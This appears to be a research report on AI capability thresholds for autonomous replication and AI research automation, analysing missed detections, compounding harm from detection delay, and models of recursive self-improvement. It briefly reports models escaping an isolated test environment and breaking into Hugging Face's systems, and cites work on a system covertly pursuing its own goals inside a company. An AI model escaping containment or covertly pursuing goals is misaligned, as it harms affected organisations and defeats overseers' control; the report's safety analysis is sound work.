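# Missed autonomy and AI research capabilities: why the errors may compound

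## Capability tests, thresholds and the two ways they can be wrong

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test new models for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm. Several have published safety frameworks, in which a company names the abilities it will look for and says what it will do once a model has them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model is safe enough to use. Some thresholds concern help with biological weapons or hacking. Developers and outside testers also look for autonomous replication and AI research automation, which depend less on what a malicious user asks for.

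### The two capabilities

Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains computing resources and runs copies of itself on them without human help. The system needs money or stolen access, a machine with suitable chips, and its own weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model. It must then install the right software, start the copy and keep it running when somebody tries to shut it down. Testers usually split this process into smaller tasks. In one task, a tester gives an agent (a model with tools that let it run commands) a funded cloud account and the weights of a small stand-in model. The agent must rent a server, move the weights there, start the model and check that it answers requests. An agent that succeeds has shown only part of the ability, because the tester supplied the money and the weights, which are the hardest things for a real system to get.

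AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work that produces better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides it by job. Research scientists form hypotheses and decide which experiments should get computing power, while research engineers write the code, watch the runs and fix bugs. In RE-Bench, for example, a set of machine-learning problems, an agent receives half-finished code, a goal and a fixed amount of computing power. It edits the code, runs the scoring program and tries again until the computing power runs out.

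Partial automation of this kind is already common but uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its coding agents, working alone, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Thresholds are much higher. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) gives Amazon's threshold as a system that can replace human researchers altogether. A developer therefore has to judge how close an uneven set of skills is to covering a researcher's whole job, and no single test can settle that.

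### How a developer reaches a determination

Capability testing starts with automated tests, which a computer can score and repeat. For Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic ran the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix, and a suite of its own research tasks. The suite included writing kernels (the low-level routines that run on AI chips), training a language model and teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move. Tests like these work well as long as models fail some of them. Once a model passes nearly everything, the test is saturated, and its scores no longer distinguish a model just above the test's level from one far above it.

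Developers fill this gap with expert judgement. Specialists read what the model did and where it needed help, and compare it with models the company has already assessed. A finding can rest entirely on that comparison. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below its AI research threshold because it scored lower on every automated evaluation than Claude Mythos 5, an earlier and stronger model. This inference is sound if the finding on Mythos 5 was right, but it gives no reassurance about Sonnet 5 if that finding was wrong. Some developers also bring in outsiders at this stage. Krishna and colleagues describe how METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for autonomous abilities, reviewed Amazon's results and scoring rules on automated AI research for Nova 2.0 Lite.

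In a staff survey, a company asks employees who use a model every day what it could do in their place. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated by the time of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, so the company's finding rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic argued that a model that could not easily do the job of one of its entry-level researchers posed very little risk of automating any kind of research. With only 16 respondents, one person changing their mind moves the result by about six percentage points, and the respondents work for the company that the finding affects. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like."

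The last step is a written determination. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. They pass the decision on to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic gave its determination on AI research for Claude Opus 5 in two sentences in the summary of the model's system card, the document that accompanies its release. It found the model below the threshold because the model was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and had not dramatically accelerated progress.

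Anthropic's policy guarantees a full outside review of a Risk Report when the report has significant redactions and covers a model that the company has found to be over the AI research threshold. If the company mistakenly finds that a model is below the threshold, the policy doesn't guarantee the review most likely to catch the mistake. The trust can still ask for a full review, and the company can choose to invite reviewers, as it did with METR in 2026.

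### Two yardsticks: time horizon and the ECI

One of the two summary measures used repeatedly in these decisions is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's staff collect tasks, most of them in software, time skilled people on them, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is shorter at higher success rates. With β equal to 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. Because the horizon measures human working time, a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model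 can do everything a person does in two hours, since the horizon is an average over the tasks in the set. It becomes unreliable when the set contains too few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). Fitting all these values together places two models on one scale even if they share few tests, provided that other models link those tests. The units are arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Plotted against time, the scores show whether general progress is speeding up, which matters to a company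 whose threshold refers to the pace of progress, as Anthropic's partly does. They don't show why the pace changed, and they measure a model's research ability only roughly because they are built from tests of many other things.

Neither measure observes AI research inside a company. Chan and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and barely test generating and ranking research ideas. They add that it is unclear how benchmark gains translate into productivity when real working conditions interfere. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research have also become harder to measure.

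### False negatives and false positives

A determination can be wrong in two ways. A false negative is a finding that a model is below a threshold it has reached, and a false positive is a finding that a model is at or above a threshold it has not reached.

| | Developer finds the model below the threshold | Developer finds the model at or above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is in fact below** | Correct finding: the safeguards tied to the threshold are not yet due | False positive: the developer adds safeguards or delays work that the model does not yet call for |
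| **Model is in fact at or above** | False negative: the developer carries on as though the ability were absent | Correct finding: the safeguards come into force |

The table makes the problem look simpler than it is, because no one tells the developer the true answer afterwards. A developer that misses a research capability may see only that work is going well, whereas a doctor who misses an infection often finds out when the patient gets worse. Thresholds also contain words such as "substitute" and "dramatic", so two honest readers of the same evidence can disagree about which row a model belongs in.

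In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it "plausible" that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed an early warning threshold. This is a possible false negative, not a confirmed one. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed a few days later. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents about the threshold. In the system card, Anthropic found that the new model was below it, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a stock-market filing the next day, the company declared the threshold met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the whole company, but someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood where Anthropic thought it stood. In *Fable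 and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi rejected the finding on the model itself, because METR had just estimated that closely related models had nearly doubled the pace of progress inside Anthropic.

A classification error is a wrong statement in a document, and it does harm only through what the developer then permits or leaves unguarded. The developer might release a model it would otherwise have held back, give an agent access it would have refused, protect the weights with weaker security, or leave research work unlogged. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a related distinction between skill and danger. It argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm, and that how much it weakens the constraint depends on what the actor already has and which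 barriers remain.

The same missed capability can therefore matter a great deal at one company and very little at another. The measures Anthropic lists for its AI research threshold include logging all critical AI development work and having AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. A false negative removes little protection if those logs already exist for other reasons, but it leaves a real gap if the company was waiting for the threshold before building them. METR's review assessed risk separately from the threshold, agreeing with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but doubting that the models were below the warning threshold. Conversely, a correct finding prevents no harm if the safeguards that follow it do not work.

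### Use inside the company before release

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. For many dangers, release is a sensible time to check, because most people who might misuse a model cannot get access earlier unless they steal it. But autonomy and AI research capabilities can be dangerous without outside users. A model that can do AI research starts to affect later models as soon as the company's researchers start using it. Before release, a model that could replicate on its own is already running on large amounts of computing power, and quite possibly close to its own weights.

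Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, and warned that a large acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until its products appeared. Evidence of a gap between internal and public models emerged within the year. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and development and found an acceleration driven by unreleased systems, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this result, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk.

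An autonomous system can also cause trouble in the outside world while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CSIS treats the episode as a case of dangerous ability and unwanted behaviour in one system, though nothing in that account shows a model setting up copies of itself.

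A rule that takes effect at release can miss risks from a model's internal use. Amazon's framework, as Krishna and colleagues describe it, requires a risk assessment before each release is deployed, which leaves open what happens to a model that only employees use. Anthropic's policy goes further. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from automated research, or from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, well above those of the models already analysed in public. This closes part of the gap, but the 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, so they would not start after a false negative.

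This report examines the claim that missing either autonomy or AI research capabilities is unusually harmful, because the missed ability can speed up the development of later models or weaken the checks on them, so each further month of delay in detecting it does more harm than the last. Under the same claim, a false positive does limited harm because it mostly slows the developer's own work.

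## When a missed capability costs more the longer it goes unnoticed

Detection delay is the time between a model crossing a threshold and the developer or an outside body recognising it. A longer delay increases the total harm from almost any missed capability. If the claim about autonomy and AI research is right, the harm added each month also rises, because of what the missed capability has already done.

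### Bounded and compounding errors

Let m(t) be the extra harm that the mistake sets in motion per month, t months after the crossing, compared with what a correct finding would have led to. Harm counts in full in the month that sets it in motion, even if people feel it years later. The cost of a delay of T months is the sum over the whole delay:

C(T) = ∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt

An error is bounded if C(T) has a ceiling or grows no faster than in proportion to T. C(T) has a ceiling if, for example, the missed skill works only against one software flaw and the software's owners fix it. C(T) grows in proportion to T if the model does the same harm every month. An error compounds if m(t) rises during the delay because the error's effects strengthen whatever caused them. An error can have a rising m(t) without compounding. If a company sells access to more customers each month, a missed skill will probably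 do more harm each month, but that growth comes from sales, and the company can stop it by capping them.

Suppose that a missed capability starts by doing 1 unit of harm a month. The harm either stays at that level or doubles every four months, so that m(t) = 2^(t/4). In the doubling case the integral comes to

C(T) = (4 / ln 2) × (2^(T/4) − 1) ≈ 5.77 × (2^(T/4) − 1)

| Detection delay | Cost if harm is steady | Cost if harm doubles every 4 months |
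|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 3 | 3.9 |
| 6 months | 6 | 10.6 |
| 12 months | 12 | 40.4 |

The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured a doubling time for this kind of harm. Doubling makes little difference over short delays. After three months, the total harm is about 30% higher with doubling than without, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of harm from AI. A developer that reliably caught its mistakes within three months would therefore have little reason to care whether they compound. After a year, the total is more than three times what it would be without doubling, and the twelfth month alone adds about 7 units. How short a delay must be for doubling not to matter depends on the doubling time. If the harm doubled every month, a three-month delay would already cause about 10 units of harm.

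### Large, irreversible and repeated harm

A compounding error can do less harm than a steady one. Steady harm of 10 units a month adds up to 120 units in a year, three times as much as the doubling harm in the table. The doubling harm takes about 21 months to catch up.

Whether harm compounds is also a separate question from whether it can be reversed. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, contrast local harm that does not spread with harm that spreads and ends in widespread, irreversible damage. But harm can have one of these properties without the other. If a thief copies a model's weights, nobody can undo the loss, but the theft does not in itself cause further thefts. A flaw in training data could pass through several generations of models and still be reversible if the developer had kept an older,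 clean model. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly argue that a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control does not establish a catastrophe, because existing safeguards may still have a margin to spare.

Taleb and colleagues show that somebody who keeps taking a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined. If the chance is one in 10,000 each time, the total chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 exposures and 63% after 10,000. This total never grows faster than in proportion to the number of exposures, so a missed capability that creates the same small chance of disaster every month is a bounded error, even if the disaster would be total. "Bounded" describes only how the harm grows with delay, and the harm may still be intolerable.

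### Hacking, biology and research

The simplest case is a missed hacking skill that criminals use at a steady rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models the expected yearly harm from cyberattacks as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. A missed skill can raise any of these. The paper roughly estimates global harm from cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion a year. If a missed skill raised that by 1% and the rate then stayed level, the mistake would cost around $400 million every month. That monthly cost would begin to compound if the attackers spent their takings on more attacks.

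Biological capability is harder to place, because an outbreak feeds on itself as infected people infect others. But the outbreak grows at the same speed whether or not the developer corrects its finding about the model. Each month of misclassification adds another chance that somebody uses the model to start one. If that chance stays the same from month to month, the expected harm is the monthly chance times the full harm of an outbreak times the number of months of delay, so it grows in proportion to the delay. The error is therefore bounded, even though the harm from an outbreak compounds. Missing a biological capability may still be worse than missing an autonomy or AI research capability. Anterola and colleagues point out that successful sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that no one can check estimates of their frequency, success rate or harm against data.

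The error from missing a research capability can compound only if AI help produces a model that helps more. Suppose instead that AI help raises a company's research to one and a half times its old pace and the pace stays there. After six unnoticed months the company is three months ahead of where its testing schedule assumes, and after twelve it is six months ahead, so the lead grows in proportion to the delay. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for cases where a system helps to build the next one, which then needs less effort for a similar advance or gets further on the same resources. It uses "recursive self-improvement" only if such gains continue along a whole sequence of systems.

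A missed research capability also isn't tied to one type of harm, so Anterola and colleagues don't apply their attempts-and-success formula to it. They argue that faster progress would worsen every kind of misuse, because defences built against today's models may not keep up with newer ones, and that it might also make new models harder to understand. In effect, missing a research capability makes it more harmful to miss other capabilities later.

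### The argument in five premises

The case for treating these errors as unusually costly rests on five premises:

1. A developer can miss the crossing of a threshold.
2. The missed ability enters the making of later models, or of the checks on them.
3. Its effect outgrows the obstacles to further progress.
4. Evidence of the mistake arrives too late to correct it.
5. A false positive costs less than a false negative, and the developer can undo it.

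The closest published version of this argument is a research note by Davidson (2025), *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, which its author calls rough. It covers AI research but not replication, where copies could make further copies without the model ever helping to build a successor.

The easiest premise to accept is that developers can fail to notice when a model has crossed a capability threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risks, and notes that some developers have been unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in their own models. If tests were reliable, developers would notice a crossing with almost no delay, and it would make no difference how fast harm grew.

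Whether a missed ability reaches later models depends on how the company uses the model that has it. Companies often use new models for their own research before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, considers a company that unknowingly gives such work to a system covertly pursuing its own goals. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that if a system can change code that other systems depend on and launch training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. If the company kept the model away from research and oversight, the missed ability could still do harm through ordinary use, but the error would not compound in this way. Automation could also improve oversight. Chan and colleagues list ways it might narrow the gap between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight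 it gets, such as by freeing researchers' time for checking or by leaving more detailed logs than human work does.

The third premise is the most doubtful at present. In many industries, research effort has risen while each unit of effort has yielded less, so a better AI researcher may meet harder problems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a one-point rise in the ECI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more labour or computing power, and that the actual figure is about 9% and rising. If harm tracks capability, AI's own contribution could not yet sustain the steady doubling in the table. Harm per month could still rise, but by a smaller percentage each month. If research got harder faster than AI's help grew, harm per month would level off and the error would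 be bounded.

A compounding error does more harm the later the evidence arrives. Taleb and colleagues observe that waiting for proof fails when the proof is the disaster itself. Davidson has a narrower worry. He concedes that one of his warning signs, that AI has already doubled the pace of software progress, gives little notice if acceleration is sudden. A serious counterargument is that harm becomes easier to notice as it grows. In the doubling example, the monthly harm after a year is eight times what it was at the start, which should make it easier to notice. How much easier depends on where the harm shows up, since extra speed inside a company may look like success. If the evidence came early, the total harm would stay near the top of the table, where compounding makes little difference.

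The fifth premise concerns false alarms. Davidson suggests a way to limit the harm from a suspected one. If a model passes a test meant to trigger a pause but the developer doubts that it would speed up research much, the developer pauses, gives a few employees access, and measures the model's effect on their productivity in a randomised trial. A few weeks of this would do little harm. But Stix and colleagues expect automated research to favour whoever is already ahead, and in such a race the harm from a needless pause could compound too, through the same feedback. Davidson would let a developer exceed its own limit on the speed of progress if keeping to it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. If false alarms do as much harm as missed capabilities, the compounding harm from missed capabilities is no reason to lean towards caution.

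### The break-even probability

These costs determine how sure a developer should be before it acts. Let p be the probability, once testing is over, that the model has crossed the threshold. Treating it as crossed has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Treating it as not crossed has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. Caution is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

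p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, the break-even point is 50%. If a false negative is nine times as harmful, it is 10%. This rule is standard in machine learning, and Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI also acted under uncertainty, applying its "High" biological classification to GPT-5 as a precaution while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

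Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Safeguards take money and time even when a model needs them, so C_FN is the harm they would have prevented minus that expense. With the example's units read this way, the break-even probabilities are as follows.

| Expected delay | False positive costs 3 units in all: steady harm | False positive costs 3 units in all: doubling harm | False positive costs 1 unit per month of delay: steady harm | False positive costs 1 unit per month of delay: doubling harm |
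|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 43% | 50% | 43% |
| 6 months | 33% | 22% | 50% | 36% |
| 12 months | 20% | 7% | 50% | 23% |

The break-even point falls to 7% partly because the 3 units are fixed, so a longer delay lowers it even when harm is steady. The two right-hand columns isolate the effect of compounding because both errors last equally long there, so delay changes the break-even point only if the harm grows.

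The possibility that harm compounds matters even if a developer is unsure of it. If the developer gives compounding a one-in-three chance and expects a 12-month delay, the expected harm from a miss is about 21 units. With a false positive at 3 units, the break-even point is 12%. Uncertainty about the delay also raises the expected harm. An even chance of no delay or a 12-month delay averages six months, but under doubling the expected harm is about 20 units, nearly twice that of a delay of exactly six months.

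The rule can't distinguish between models if the harm from a miss is infinite, which is how Taleb and colleagues treat permanent ruin. The break-even point would then be zero, and a developer would have to treat every model as over every threshold. They accept that cost-benefit reasoning no longer works in such cases and reserve strict precaution for harm that is both global and irreversible. Harm that doubles steadily over a limited delay is finite, so the rule still separates models that need safeguards from models that don't.

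In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) show that the medical version of the rule requires the probability of disease to be independent of the value placed on the outcomes, so it fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent. Thresholds that refer to the pace of AI progress have the same defect. Unusually fast progress raises both the probability of a crossing and the harm that missing it would probably do, so a developer can't settle the harm first and then look up the probability. For patients already known to be at risk, Djulbegovic and colleagues ask instead how high the risk of the event must be before treatment is worthwhile. The equivalent question for AI research is how much acceleration justifies safeguards. Davidson proposes three times the 2020–23 pace of software progress, with a warning at two times. Anterola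 and colleagues propose five times the earlier trend in overall progress, lasting at least three months. They take this figure from the companies' existing wording, not from an estimate of the consequences.

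## How AI that does AI research can speed up its successors

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore build a still better successor. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion may not follow if research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. So whether the error from missing a research capability compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

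### The loop and its dividing line

AI that does AI research can speed up its successors by improving algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency doubles when researchers reach the same ability with half the computing power. Better algorithms let the company train a more capable model on the same chips and then use that model for research. If it gets more done than its predecessor did, the next improvement in efficiency comes sooner or is larger, and the cycle repeats.

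Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that this loop matters more in the near term than the one that runs through better chips, because a company can put a new model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They also estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

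Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total elasticity is the sum over all the loops. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the yearly improvement in it, and C the capability of the resulting AI. In their baseline model,

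total elasticity = ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A)

The term ε(Ȧ, A) is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. The product is the effect of the loop through AI, which multiplies how much capability responds to better algorithms by how much further improvement responds to capability. Suppose the direct effect is 0.3 and the loop contributes 0.8. A 1% rise in efficiency then raises the yearly improvement by 1.1%. Because the improvement rises by a larger percentage than efficiency does, the growth rate goes up even though the company has hired nobody and bought no chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the two effects to add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. Below 1, the percentage rate falls unless the company adds people or computing power.

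### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

To apply this condition, Cunningham and colleagues take growth rates from earlier studies. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, a combined measure of staff and computing power. Each doubling of efficiency has therefore taken about a doubling of effort. In Epoch AI's data, a doubling of training computing power goes with a rise of about 4.5 points on the ECI, and the researchers assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The loop can then sustain itself only if a 4.5-point rise doubles research effort, or increases it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so that upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet the condition.

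The 9% estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing two Claude models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not conclusively shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. This gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, below the 1 at which it would sustain itself.

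The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, taken from the system card of a different model (Claude Mythos Preview), and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Research output also rises less than engineers' speed, because research depends on more than human work. For both reasons, 9% per point is too high for the period as a whole. But the gain per point is probably rising, which an average over 16 points doesn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added 19%, well above the threshold. The calibration also predates METR's November measurement of research speed inside Anthropic.

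The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It is based on a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, but a 2026 estimate that covers more of the development process puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to about 23%.

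Spending offers a separate check on the gain per point. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the gain should equal the share of research spending used to run AI models, times a factor that older data put between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at the top of that range, about half of all research spending would have to be used to run AI for the gain to reach 15%. That would be a very large share, but no public data show the actual figure. This check gives reasonable grounds to doubt that the loop had become self-sustaining by mid-2026, but it is too weak to rule that out.

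### Why ideas get harder to find

Research in fields such as agriculture and drug development yields less per unit of effort over time, because people find the easier ideas first. Economists often describe this with a model by Charles Jones, which Ord sets out in the following form (with different letters for the exponents):

Ȧ = δ × L^a × A^(1−b)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent a is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b is above 0 because each advance leaves harder ones to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of A falls over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies, including Eth and Davidson (2025), whose estimates imply this for AI software when AI does not contribute to the research.

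Automation changes the result because labour is no longer fixed. Ord describes a model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) in which AI does research as well as a person. Labour then equals computing power multiplied by A, the efficiency with which AI uses it, so A enters the equation a second time. With computing power held fixed, the yearly improvement is proportional to A^(1+a−b). Fully automated research therefore accelerates if a is greater than b, or equivalently if the ratio a/b, which economists call the return to research, is above 1. This is true even though each idea is harder to find than the last.

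Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1 in their calibration. Chan and colleagues cite higher estimates by Ho and Whitfill, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the return stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 1.5 years. Combining the same range with the 9% gain from today's partial automation gives a loop strength between 0.68 and 1.07, which is below the threshold of 1 over most of the range.

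Few studies have estimated these returns, and they rely on limited data. After reviewing earlier estimates, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns to software research may be high enough for runaway growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive. Chan and colleagues, who include people from OpenAI and Anthropic, write that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed, though they think newer systems are probably close. Citing a theoretical result by Davidson and co-authors, they add that an explosion could happen even if AI cannot do some tasks, provided automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation. Limits on computing power and experiments could also slow the loop.

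A loop may also stay above 1 only for a while, because AI is likely to help with some parts of model-building much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If each accounts for half the cost and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls to 55%. Making that process free would only lower the total to 50%, so the gains stall until AI also improves the other process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If kernels already use half of a chip's capacity, neither humans nor AI can improve them by more than a factor of two.

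Published work on self-improving AI points to the same unevenness. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, while people audit the results. Self-training works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Many AI research tasks can be checked this way, but the choice of which problem deserves attention can't. The survey can't show how far the leading companies have gone, because outsiders know only what those companies publish about their internal practice.

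### Growth with a delay

A better model speeds up research only after the company has trained it, checked it and put it to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into a model of a small lead in capability, meaning the gap between where a company is and where it would otherwise have been. Without feedback a lead shrinks, because the company has reached harder problems and advances more slowly than it would have done further back. Feedback from AI adds to the lead. The reproduction number R compares the two effects:

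R = realised gain / hardening of the frontier

Realised gain is how strongly a small rise in capability increases later research productivity. It includes only gains that survive the whole development process, so code that fails review and experiments that never run add nothing. Hardening, written σ, is how fast research productivity falls as capability rises. If capability is measured by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the ratio R is the same as the loop strength that Cunningham and colleagues calibrated at about 0.56.

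The lead eventually grows or shrinks at a rate λ that satisfies

λ + vσ = vσR × e^(−λτ)

Here v is the speed at which capability advances, and τ is the time an improvement takes to speed up research. As an example, let τ be half a year and vσ be 1 per year, so that without feedback a lead would shrink to 37% of its original size in a year.

| R | Growth rate λ, per year | Established lead of 1 unit, one year later | Sudden lead of 1 unit, one year later |
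|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | −0.34 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.28 |

Once a lead has been through several rounds of the loop, it grows at the rate λ. If the developer then takes another year to notice the missed capability, the lead becomes about a third larger at R = 1.5 and two and a half times as large at R = 3. At R = 0.56, it shrinks by more than a quarter over that year and will eventually disappear.

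A sudden lead, by contrast, shrinks at first whatever the value of R. Suppose a company starts using a model whose research ability it has missed, and this puts it one unit ahead. The lead shrinks because none of the gain feeds back into further progress for half a year. At R = 1.5, the lead is still below its starting size after a year and takes about 20 months to exceed it. A developer that looked for acceleration after 12 months would see that the lead had shrunk and could easily conclude that the effect was dying out.

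Burtsev's most important result for detection is that a system can pass R = 1 before any acceleration is visible. At R = 1.1, the lead in this example grows by less than 7% a year. Nobody could reliably detect that growth in a capability curve that also reflects new staff, new chips and the timing of releases. Fast progress doesn't show that R is above 1 either. A company that doubles its research staff may raise v, but v multiplies both the feedback and the rate at which the lead shrinks, so R stays the same. Estimating R requires measuring how much each improvement in AI research ability contributes to the next one.

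Extra resources can make a growing lead grow faster, but its growth rate cannot exceed ln R / τ, because the lead can multiply by at most R in each round of length τ. With half-year rounds, it can grow at most 2.25-fold a year at R = 1.5 and ninefold at R = 3. Ord likewise finds that capability cannot rise towards infinity in a finite time unless the length of each round shrinks towards zero. A shorter development cycle therefore makes the same detection delay more harmful, because more rounds fit into it.

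The loop can also run through several companies. One company's discovery may improve tools that another uses, and some of the second company's progress may then help the first. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number (R) of 0.6 from their own work, and each adds another 0.5 to the other's R. Their combined R is 1.1, so a lead at either company would grow even though neither could sustain it alone. A developer that measured only its own loop would miss this growth.

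### One-off, fading and growing gains

A missed ability gives a one-off gain if it improves something as far as it can be improved. For example, a model might make its company's kernels twice as fast, after which they cannot get any faster. The next model benefits from twice the effective computing power, but another year without detection does not produce a second doubling. The missed ability might still cause serious harm through the stronger model it helped build.

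The gain fades if R is below 1. While the company keeps using the missed ability, it creates new leads as the older ones shrink, and the total lead levels off at 1 / (1 − R) times what it would have been without feedback, or about 2.3 times at R = 0.56. If harm is proportional to the lead, harm per month levels off too, and the error is bounded. At R = 0.56, an estimate that ignored the feedback would still put the eventual monthly harm at less than half its true size.

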